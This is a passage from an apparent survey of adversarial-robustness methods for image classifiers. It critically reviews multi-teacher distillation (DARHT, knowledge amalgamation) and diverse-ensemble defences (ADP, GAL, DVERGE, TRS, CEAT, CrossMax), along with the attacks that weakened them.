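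Li and colleagues use the term "single-teacher ceiling" to mean that a student with one teacher cannot outperform that teacher. They cite RSLAD as a method constrained by this ceiling, but the limit is not strict, since some RSLAD students have outperformed their teachers under AutoAttack. They also do not report their own teachers' accuracies, so their results do not show that having two teachers lets a student outperform either one.

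The method weights the teachers separately for each image. It divides the robust teacher's highest class probability by the clean teacher's, and a larger ratio gives the robust teacher more weight. The table shows the effect under PGD attacks on ImageNet photographs. The baseline uses only the robust teacher, and the attack budgets are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Student | Clean, one teacher | Clean, two teachers | Budget 1, one teacher | Budget 1, two teachers | Budget 4, one teacher | Budget 4, two teachers |
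| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B-32 | 61.84% | 63.48% | 49.00% | 49.34% | 13.76% | 12.92% |
| ResNet-101 | 45.84% | 49.48% | 20.44% | 27.30% | 0.62% | 1.62% |

The paper's main claim is that robust accuracy for ViT-B-32 rose by 4.32 points, from 45.02% to 49.34%. In the results table, however, the baseline is 49.00%, so the gain is 0.34 points. ResNet-101 improved much more at the smallest perturbation budget. The evaluation used only the PGD attack, and testing with AutoAttack could change such small differences.

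The weighting experiments show that a clean teacher can easily dominate the student's training. When both teachers had equal weight in the loss, clean accuracy rose from 61.96% to 72.14%, but robust accuracy fell from 34.56% to 11.54%. The confidence-based weights gave 63.48% clean accuracy and 34.78% robust accuracy. A fixed 6-to-1 ratio in favour of the robust teacher did about as well, with 63.88% and 34.42%, so a well-chosen constant may be enough.

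Li's group also prove a lower bound on the student's margin, the lead of the correct class's logit over the highest other logit. Suppose that each of the student's logits is within Δ of the teachers' weighted average, and that none of them changes by more than L per unit of l2 distance. After a perturbation of size ε, the student's margin is at least

(weighted average of the teachers' margins) − 2Δ − 2Lε

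They interpret this as robustness that the student inherits from its teachers. But the formula uses the teachers' margins on the clean image, so a teacher with no robustness but large clean margins would give an equally good bound. The protection comes from a small L, a property of the student, and the proof does not connect L to the teachers' robustness.

### Teachers with different architectures

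The argument for using several robust teachers depends on how well adversarial examples transfer between networks. Convolutional networks, such as ResNets, pass small filters over an image, while vision transformers split it into patches and relate the patches to one another. An example made against one kind of network often fails against the other. For this reason, Deng, Palmer and colleagues (2024) proposed DARHT, which combines teachers of both kinds, in *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*.

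The DARHT student has its usual output and an additional set of outputs for each teacher. It learns the true label with the usual output and imitates each teacher with that teacher's set, so it does not have to fit a single compromise between the teachers. Each training image is either clean or attacked, with equal probability, and the teachers receive the same version as the student.

A teacher's weight is proportional to exp(−cross-entropy), which equals the probability it gives to the correct class. If two teachers give that class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are two thirds and one third.

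The most informative test varied the teachers of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. All the teachers received the same kind of adversarial training, but when two shared an architecture, the second used a different setting. Auto-PGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Teachers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Auto-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two WideResNets | 63.6% | 20.1% |
| Two vision transformers | 63.8% | 21.0% |
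| One of each | 65.4% | 22.9% |
| Two of each | 67.1% | 24.3% |

Using two teachers with different architectures added 1.9 points of robust accuracy over the better of the same-architecture pairs. Doubling the mixed pair to four teachers added another 1.4 points. The comparison does not include four teachers of a single architecture, so it is unclear how much of the second gain came simply from having more teachers.

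Varying the teachers' training method had less effect. When Deng's group replaced one of two teachers with a network trained by TRADES, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.9% to 50.6% under PGD and from 50.3% to 51.7% under a Carlini–Wagner attack.

They also measured how often adversarial examples made against the student fooled its teachers. The rate was 39.58% with mixed teachers, 46.48% with two ResNets and 49.81% with two vision transformers. These results fit their explanation but do not test it directly, because it requires that attacks on one teacher fail against the other, and the experiment measured transfer from student to teacher.

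### DARHT against other methods

Deng and colleagues report relative gains in weighted accuracy under Auto-PGD of at least 3.26% on CIFAR-10, 3.66% on CIFAR-100 and 25.75% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-100 the gain is 1.62 points, from 44.22% for RSLAD to 45.84% for DARHT, and it comes from clean accuracy. DARHT scored 66.98% on clean images, compared with 57.91% for RSLAD, but its accuracy under Auto-PGD was almost six points lower, at 24.70% compared with 30.52%.

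On Tiny ImageNet, DARHT beat the other two distillation methods in both respects, but Deng's group had to reproduce those methods. The MTARD student they trained reached only 40.90% clean accuracy, compared with 52.98% in Zhao's tests. Zhao's MTARD student also had a weighted accuracy of 34.91% under AutoAttack. DARHT's was slightly lower, at 34.33%, under Auto-PGD, which is only one part of AutoAttack. The 25.75% gain may come more from weak baselines than from mixed teachers. An adversarially trained network with no teacher was also more robust than DARHT, at 21.96% against 20.45%.

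The DARHT student uses random dropout and averages several runs for each image. If the randomness is active during an attack, the gradient changes from run to run, which can cause gradient masking. An adaptive attack would average the gradient over many runs, but the paper reports no such attack. The results for Square Attack, which needs no gradient, do not settle whether masking occurred. On CIFAR-100, DARHT's accuracy was 29.94% under Square Attack and 24.70% under Auto-PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, Square Attack was the stronger of the two, reducing accuracy to 18.74%, compared with 20.45% under Auto-PGD. Masking can produce this result, but Square Attack also beat Auto-PGD on the three other networks in the Tiny ImageNet test.

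### Teachers trained on different adversarial examples

Teachers can also share an architecture but learn from different attacked images. In *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, Mohajer Hamidi and Ye (2024) make several adversarial examples from each image and give each of three teachers a different one. The student receives the clean image and learns to match a combination of the teachers' logits. All four networks train at the same time.

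Repeated runs of PGD tend to end at similar images. The method gets more varied ones by using Stein variational gradient descent, which updates a group of perturbed images together. One part of each update raises the loss, as in PGD, and the other pushes the images away from each other. On a single CIFAR-10 photograph, ten examples made this way were on average 4.6 times as far apart as ten from PGD, and their average loss was slightly lower (37.8 compared with 41.2).

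Mohajer Hamidi and Ye tried several ways to combine the teachers' logits. The one that usually worked best gives the most weight to the teacher with the highest loss, which is the opposite of DARHT's rule. If two teachers give the correct class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are one third and two thirds. The rule is meant to follow the worst case, as adversarial training does, but it makes the student copy most from the teacher that is doing worst. Neither paper tests the other's rule.

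Mohajer Hamidi and Ye report that their students were more robust than students trained with three-teacher versions of ARD and RSLAD, including under AutoAttack. The advantage depended on the varied examples. When they used PGD with random starting points instead, a ResNet-18 student scored 50.51% on CIFAR-10, below the 52.27% that three-teacher RSLAD reached with the same weighting rule.

### Four teachers and a student that sees only clean images

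In Mohajer Hamidi and Ye's method, the teachers still receive attacked images while the student learns. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, use no attacked images at that stage. They first adversarially train four copies of a small convolutional network as teachers, each with a different attack: FGSM, two of its variants (FFGSM and RFGSM), and PGD. The student then learns from the true labels and the teachers' outputs on clean images.

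The method bases each teacher's weight on the cosine similarity between its logits and the student's. It adds 1 to the similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and divides the result by the total for all four teachers. With similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.21, close to a plain average. Ullah and colleagues describe this as favouring the most reliable teachers, but the formula doesn't measure correctness, so a teacher that makes the same mistake as the student gets a higher weight than one that corrects it.

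The table gives their results on MNIST with a budget of 0.1.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FFGSM | RFGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 98.89% | 21.92% | 40.40% | 11.66% | 12.25% |
| Student of the FGSM teacher | 97.22% | 95.79% | 51.16% | 48.36% | 52.79% |
| Student of the PGD teacher | 94.11% | 40.91% | 36.67% | 41.95% | 90.94% |
| Student of all four teachers | 97.66% | 95.55% | 93.10% | 93.76% | 92.98% |

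On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the four-teacher student scored 91.19% on clean images and about 90% under every attack. Ullah's group conclude that the method generalises to unseen perturbations. The student was trained without attacked images, but each of the four test attacks had been used to train one of its teachers. All four attacks also follow the sign of the gradient, so they search for the same kind of perturbation in different ways.

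The accuracy scores give stronger reasons for doubt. PGD normally finds more adversarial examples than FGSM within the same budget. The PGD teacher's student scored 90.94% under PGD, so it should have done about as well or better under FGSM, but it scored 40.91%. This could have happened if the tests reused adversarial examples made against another copy of the network and each teacher had learned to recognise the patterns of one attack. The paper does mention transferring attacks between copies. On Fashion-MNIST, the FGSM-trained network even scored higher on attacked images (97.34%) than on clean ones (92.09%), which suggests that the attack made the images easier to classify.

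The tables also label the networks inconsistently. Three of the four rows for single-teacher students match the figures given elsewhere for the teachers. The final student was not tested with AutoAttack, so the high scores are weak evidence of robustness. They also contrast with results from Goldblum's group on CIFAR-10, where a 5% weight on the true labels removed most of the robustness that a student had gained from clean images.

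### One attack type for all the teachers

The table sets out how the robust teachers differed in each study and the main tests of the student.

| Method | Differences among the robust teachers | Main tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-MTARD | Only one robust teacher | AutoAttack |
| Dual-teacher information bottleneck | Only one robust teacher | AutoAttack |
| Two-teacher CLIP | Only one robust teacher | PGD |
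| DARHT | Architecture and training method | Auto-PGD, Square Attack |
| Three teachers with varied examples | Adversarial examples within one l-infinity budget | AutoAttack |
| Four teachers, clean-image student | Attack algorithm | FGSM and its variants, PGD |

None of these tests used an attack type that was new to the student's teachers, and none of the studies reports an adaptive attack. The lack of adaptive attacks is a bigger concern for DARHT, which uses random dropout, and for the clean-image student, whose results already look suspicious. It matters less for a student that is a plain network at test time, because AutoAttack can already follow its gradients.

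Mohajer Hamidi and Ye tested a new attack type, Fog, on a variant of their method with no separate teachers. In this variant, three networks of equal size train together, each on its own adversarial examples, and all learn from their combined logits. Fog covers the image with artificial fog in a pattern chosen to cause an error. On CIFAR-10, the best of three ResNet-18 networks classified 46.79% of the fogged images correctly. An ensemble trained with MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images, scored 42.80%, and a TRADES ensemble scored 39.48%. The same ResNet-18 scored 60.03% under PGD. Much of its robustness therefore did not carry over to fog.

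## Ensembles trained to disagree

Unlike a student distilled from several teachers, an ensemble uses all its members at test time, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. But ordinary networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same adversarial examples, so researchers began to train ensembles whose members would disagree under attack. The best-known method, Adaptive Diversity Promoting (2019), had 48.4% accuracy under attack in its first tests but 0% in a later test with the same perturbation budget. Ensembles have done better when developers trained the members together on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble.

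### Why a vote among ordinary networks fails

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trace the shared failures to non-robust features, which are patterns of pixels that help to predict the class but mean nothing to a person. A small perturbation can change these patterns. Networks trained separately on the same images learn similar ones, so an adversarial example made against one member often transfers to the others.

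A white-box attacker does not even have to rely on transfer. An ensemble of K members usually outputs the average of their probabilities:

F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + F_K(x)) / K

The attacker can compute the gradient of this average and run PGD on it as on any single network. Differences between the members' gradients make the attack only somewhat harder. If two members have loss gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, a step halfway between the two directions still raises each loss at 71% of the rate of a step along its own gradient. With three gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other, the figure is 58%.

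Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared one ordinary WideResNet with a plain pair on CIFAR-10, at the usual l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under 20 steps of PGD, the single network kept 9% accuracy and the pair kept 38%. Under 500 steps, the single network kept 4% and the pair 2%, so the second network had only slowed the attack down.

Counting votes instead of averaging probabilities does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a majority vote among three networks, two of which used only 2 or 4 bits for each weight and activation. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three outputs instead of the vote, and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031 (again 8 on the 0-to-255 scale).

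### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They tested three combinations, all of which try to detect adversarial examples and reject them:

- Feature squeezing runs the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much.
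- An ensemble of specialists has one network that knows all ten digits and 20 that each know only some of them. Low agreement among them marks an image as suspicious.
- The third combination joins three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejects an image if any of them objects.

Feature squeezing had appeared to work very well against attackers who did not know about it, and its developers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked MNIST images. He et al. defeated all three combinations of defences with an attack designed for each. The table gives the average l2 size of the perturbation that each attack needed.

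| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

On MNIST, fooling a combination of two squeezing methods took a perturbation only 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination appears weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the search for attacks on colour reduction missed some smaller perturbations. An image that passes the combined test gives similar outputs with and without colour reduction, so it should usually fool colour reduction alone too.

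The specialists used 21 networks but increased the perturbation an attacker needed by only 81% over an undefended network, compared with about 245% for feature squeezing on the same dataset.

He and colleagues also measured how often adversarial examples transferred between the detectors. Examples made to evade one detector evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. One of the three detectors added little to the combination, because examples made against either of the others evaded it at least 92% of the time.

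### Adaptive Diversity Promoting

The members in these combinations had not been trained to fail differently. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, added this aim to the training loss. Their method, Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), trains all the members at once and minimises

CE(F₁, y) + … + CE(F_K, y) − α · H(F) − β · log D

The cross-entropy terms train each member on the correct class y. H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and D measures the diversity of the members' predictions for the wrong classes. Because D leaves out the correct class, the members can agree on it while differing about the others.

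To compute D, the training program takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales them to a vector of length 1. These vectors are the columns of a matrix M, and

D = det(MᵀM)

In an example with two members and three classes, cat is the correct class and dog and truck are the wrong ones. If both members give 70% to cat and 30% to dog, both wrong-class vectors are (0.3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. Every entry of MᵀM is then 1, and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the second member gives its 30% to truck instead, its scaled vector is (0, 1). The vectors are at right angles, so the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the determinant is 1. Wrong-class probabilities of (0.2, 0.1) for one member and (0.1, 0.2) for the other give an intermediate determinant of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

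The diversity term does not work without the entropy term. D depends only on the directions of the wrong-class vectors, while the cross-entropy shrinks their lengths towards zero. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the loss is lowest when every member assigns all its probability to the correct class, just as in ordinary training. The entropy term prevents this by keeping some probability on the wrong classes.

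Their formulas also give the ideal output for each member. With three members, ten classes and α = 2, each member should assign a probability of about 59% to the correct class and about 14% to each of three wrong classes that no other member uses. The members can divide up the wrong classes differently for each image, which is why the method is called "adaptive".

The loss applies only to outputs on clean training images. Pang and colleagues expected that members with different second choices would also respond differently to an attack, but the loss does not enforce this. Even if the members do respond differently, an untargeted attack can succeed. If three members each give the correct class 10% and a different wrong class 90%, the average is 10% for the correct class and 30% for each wrong one.

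### The first tests and the re-evaluation

Pang and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 (about 2.6 and 5.1 on the 0-to-255 scale). BIM is PGD that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

| Test | Plain ensemble | ADP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 93.22% | 93.44% |
| BIM, budget 0.01 | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| PGD, budget 0.01 | 23.4% | 48.4% |
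| PGD, budget 0.02 | 6.6% | 30.4% |

ADP seemed to double robust accuracy at the smaller budget without reducing clean accuracy, and training took only about 10% longer. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities. The first was that BIM was slightly stronger than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting points. The second was that ADP appeared to beat adversarial training at a budget of 0.02, but this compared ADP's 30.4% under PGD with adversarial training's 27.8% under BIM. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble led by 32.8% to 30.4%. ADP did lead under BIM, by 31.0% to 27.8%, so there was still reason for suspicion.

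The original attacks used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is just enough to reach the edge of the permitted region from the unmodified image. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel may have to move up to twice as far, which would explain why PGD did worse than BIM. Pang and colleagues ran many attacks, but BIM, PGD and a version with momentum (MIM) are so similar that they tend to fail together.

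Tramèr and colleagues took the published ADP ensemble and strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the budget at 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy of ADP |
| --- | --- |
| PGD as in the original tests | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

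The Brendel & Bethge attack works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

Most of the fall came from better settings for PGD, an attack that Pang and colleagues had already used but had stopped too early. Unlike defensive distillation, ADP had no obvious mechanism for hiding the gradient.

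### Error-correcting codes

Tramèr and colleagues also examined an ensemble in which each member answers a different yes-or-no question. The developer gives every class a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member predicts one digit of the codeword for the input's class. For example, one member might have to output 1 for cats, ships and trucks and 0 for the other classes. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs, so a few wrong digits need not change the answer.

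The developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be right for a strong attack, since a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image grey. It was too high because numerical problems ruined the gradient. The code squeezed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm for the loss.

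Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and attacked a difference of logits, a method that had also worked against defensive distillation. Accuracy fell below 20%. When they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, it fell below 5%, which showed that giving the members different tasks had not made them fail on different images.

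### Different gradients and different weaknesses

Two other methods try to reduce transfer more directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. For every pair of members, they compute the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Their Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) is

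log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b

where gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the pixels. The exponential gives the most weight to the most similar pair.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against black-box attacks, using adversarial examples made on a separately trained ensemble. With five ResNet-20 members and a perturbation budget of 0.03, GAL raised accuracy under the momentum attack from 10.2% to 50.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At three times the budget, accuracy under attack was only 11.7%.

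DVERGE, the method from Yang's group, targets the non-robust features themselves. It starts with members that have already learned from clean images, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two unrelated training images, for example a ship and a cat.
2. Perturb the ship slightly so that a hidden layer of one member responds as it does to the cat. The picture still looks like a ship, but that member will probably call it a cat.
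3. Train every other member to classify the perturbed picture as a ship.
4. Do the same with each of the other members as the source of the perturbation.

Each member of a DVERGE ensemble learns to resist perturbations that fool the others. In adversarial training, a network has to resist attacks on itself, which forces it to give up most non-robust features and lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. A DVERGE member can keep such features as long as the other members rely on different ones. Yang and colleagues report that the method nearly eliminates the transfer of attacks between members. They designed it to defend against black-box attacks and recommend adding adversarial training to protect against white-box ones.

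### Gradients at right angles and smooth members

A gradient describes the loss only at one point. If it turns quickly as the image changes, two members can have gradients at right angles on the original image and still share adversarial examples a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) makes this argument precise. A network is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the l2 distance between two images. For two β-smooth members, the paper proves that the probability that a targeted attack on one also succeeds on the other is at most

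(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on clean images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either member has for the target class on a clean image. ε is the l2 budget, B the largest possible gradient length and S the largest cosine similarity between the gradients. When S = 0, the square root is 0.71, the same factor as for two gradients at right angles above.

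Low gradient similarity guarantees little unless the members are also smooth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let the average losses be 0.05 each, ℓ = 3 and εB = 1. If the members are smooth, with βε² = 0.1, the bound is 11% for identical gradient directions and 8% for directions at right angles. If βε² is 1 instead, the bound rises to 34% for directions at right angles and no longer exists for identical directions.

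TRS (Transferability Reduced Smooth) training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. The first is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between members' gradients, because if two members had opposite gradients, a small input change that helped one would hurt the other. The second is the largest gradient length that PGD finds in a small region around each training image. Neither penalty enforces the theorem's conditions everywhere, so the bound doesn't certify the finished ensemble.

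In the white-box tests in *TRS*, GAL and ADP again did badly. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD.

| Ensemble | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, similarity penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, gradient length penalised only at the image itself | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The fourth row supports the argument about smoothness. The same ensemble scored 56.1% under single-step FGSM at a budget of 0.02, so a weak test would have made it look robust. Some of the benefit of smoothness is probably unrelated to transfer, though, because smaller gradients also make each member harder to attack on its own. In the paper's further experiments, the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the similarity penalty.

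Even TRS offers only modest protection. It kept 15.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, while a much larger adversarially trained network from Mądry's group kept 44.04% under AutoAttack at 0.031. The protection may also be specific to l-infinity attacks. The EAD attack, which penalises the l1 norm, left every ensemble in the comparison with less than 12% accuracy. But EAD has no fixed budget, and the results omit the sizes of its perturbations, so the comparison with PGD is only suggestive.

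### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

Grefenstette and colleagues tried a simpler method before any of these appeared. They treated two networks as one model, ran PGD against their averaged prediction, and trained both on the resulting examples together with clean images. The two networks differed only in their random starting values. For comparison, they also trained two robust networks separately and combined them afterwards, and trained one wider network with about as many parameters as the pair. The results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

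| Model | Clean accuracy | 500-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% |
| Two, trained separately | not reported | 47% |
| Two, trained together | 87% | 52% |

Combining two robust networks added three points, no more than widening a single network did. Training the two together added eight points. The pairs had the same architecture and size, so the difference came from generating the attacks against the ensemble during training.

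Joint training also changes the members. In a jointly trained ensemble of four, the members' clean accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, while the ensemble reached 87.6%. Under attack, the members scored between 23.7% and 43.9% on their own, and the ensemble scored 49.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that members may be more confident on the images where they are robust, so their correct predictions carry more weight in the average.

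They checked for gradient masking. The softmax applied to each member's output before averaging could hide that member's gradient, so they also attacked the logits directly, which gave the 49.7%. When they removed the softmax from the ensemble and averaged the logits instead, accuracy was 48.7%. The 52% for the pair comes from an attack through the softmax, so it may be slightly too high.

### One network drawn from many paths

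In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021) train an ensemble but use only one of its networks at test time, which avoids running every member. They replace each layer of a network with several copies that have different parameters. Choosing one copy at each layer gives a complete network, called a path. With two copies per layer, ResNet-20 contains 2²¹ paths, or about two million.

The training procedure samples a few paths at a time and applies DVERGE to them, so that each path learns to resist perturbations made against the others. The developer then keeps only one path. The developer can instead keep all the copies and choose a path at random for each input, but accuracy then varies by one or two percentage points.

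Cai and colleagues report that a single path was more robust than eight-member ensembles trained with the earlier methods ADP, GAL and DVERGE. The shared parameters are a likelier source of this robustness than disagreement between members, which cannot be the cause because only one path makes the prediction. Two random paths share half their layers on average, so a perturbation made against one also partly attacks the other, and the training comes close to ordinary adversarial training. These ensembles were also easy to beat under white-box attack, given how poorly ADP and GAL did in later tests. A disputed defence from 2024 also builds an ensemble inside one network, but lets its layers vote.

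### Collaborative ensemble training

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT), which gives extra weight in training to images on which members disagree. As in the 2018 work, the training attack targets the whole ensemble, but each member then minimises its own loss. With three members a, b and c, the vote on an image often depends on a when b and c disagree, so a's training should give that image more weight.

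The loss for member a includes a penalty for any difference between its outputs on the attacked image x̃ and the clean image x:

exp( μ · |h_b(x̃) − h_c(x̃)| ) · |fₐ(x̃) − fₐ(x)|²

Here fₐ is a's output, and h_b and h_c are the probabilities that b and c give to the correct class. With μ = 5, the exponential is 1 if b and c give the same probability, and about 33 if one gives 90% and the other 20%. A similar term with a weight λ pulls a's output on the clean image towards the correct label.

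Li and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks against 20-step PGD, MIM and a PGD version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, all with a budget of 0.031, and against AutoAttack. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. FASTEN, from 2023, was the most robust of the earlier methods in the comparison.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
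| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 43.33% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 39.82% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 42.69% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 47.73% | 44.27% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 49.90% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, λ = 5 and μ = 1 | 89.14% | 52.07% | 51.06% | 46.74% |
| CEAT, λ = 1 and μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 54.58% | 51.75% |

ADP scores 36.05% here instead of zero because Li and colleagues added adversarial training to the older methods. TRS now ranks below DVERGE, although it ranked above it in the 2021 tests. On CIFAR-100, the more robust version of CEAT reached 59.90% accuracy on clean images and 27.72% under AutoAttack.

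Most of CEAT's lead over FASTEN comes from the basic training scheme. Without the two added terms, the ensemble scored 56.36% under PGD, five points above FASTEN, and adding them raised this to 59.25%. Li and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the version without the terms, so their effect under this stronger test is unknown.

The AutoAttack score of 51.75% is surprisingly high for such small networks. Despite its name, ResNet-20 is far smaller than ResNet-18. A standard version has about 270,000 parameters, so three together have fewer than a million. The one-million-parameter student that Takahashi's group distilled scored 44.29% under AutoAttack, with lower clean accuracy. Like the 2018 ensembles, CEAT averages its members' outputs after the softmax, so an attack on the members' logits would be a useful check for gradient masking, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

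## A disputed ensemble built from the layers of one network

A single network can supply all the members of an ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attached a classifier to each of a network's layers and combined the classifiers' predictions with a new rule. In August 2024 they reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. That November, other researchers announced an attack that cut the accuracy to nearly zero, but a bug had let their attack exceed its perturbation budget. After they fixed the bug, accuracy under attack was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

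### Noisy copies at four resolutions

The defence first turns each CIFAR photograph of 32 by 32 pixels into versions 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them, so that the network receives 12 channels instead of three. It also shifts each version by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and adds random noise. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both values are several times the usual attack budget of 0.031.

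Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision. The eyes constantly make tiny movements, so the brain judges an object from a stream of slightly different images. They suggest that this helps make people hard to fool, and that a network should benefit from processing several versions of an image at once. An attacker then needs a perturbation that works at all four resolutions and for most random draws.

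The network is a ResNet152 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it briefly on the stacked CIFAR images, froze its parameters, and trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer.

They expected the layers to make a good ensemble because attacks on the network's final answer barely affected most of the earlier layers. When an attack made the last layer classify a dog as a car, most of the intermediate classifiers still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network.

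This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because each attack targeted only one layer and there was no reason to expect it to fool the others. A white-box attacker can target all the layers at once, just as earlier attackers targeted all the members of an ensemble.

### CrossMax on a small table of logits

If an ensemble averages its members' logits, an attacker can win by making one member extremely confident in a wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to prevent this. They compare it to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The rule has three steps:

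1. From each classifier's logits, subtract that classifier's highest logit. Its favourite class now has a value of 0 and the others are negative.
2. For each class, find the highest value that any classifier now gives it, and subtract this from all the values for that class.
3. For each class, take the median value across the classifiers. When the classifiers are layers of one network, take the third-highest value instead, because some layers are much less accurate than others.

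The ensemble predicts the class with the highest result. In the invented example below, the picture shows a cat and an attacker has fooled classifier C.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, logits | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B, logits | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C, logits | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| **Plain average** | 3 | 7.7 | 1 |
| A, after step 1 | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| B, after step 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| C, after step 1 | −20 | 0 | −18 |
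| A, after step 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| B, after step 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| C, after step 2 | −20 | 0 | −15 |
| **CrossMax (median)** | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The plain average predicts a dog and CrossMax predicts a cat. According to Fort and Lakshminarayanan, step 2 is meant to make a class win through consistent support from many classifiers. The example does not show why this step is needed, because an ordinary median of the original logits (4, 2 and 1) would also have predicted a cat.

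However, step 2 also raises the score of a class that all the classifiers consider unlikely. Suppose that three classifiers favour a cat, a dog and a frog respectively. Each scores the other two animals 2 below its favourite and a truck 5 below. After step 2, the truck has a value of 0 from all three classifiers, while each animal has a median of −2. CrossMax therefore predicts a truck, even though every classifier ranked it last.

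Step 2 was still needed for the measured gain. In a test on an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, robust accuracy was 22% with both steps in the right order. It was 4% with neither step or with step 1 alone, and 0% with step 2 alone or with the order reversed.

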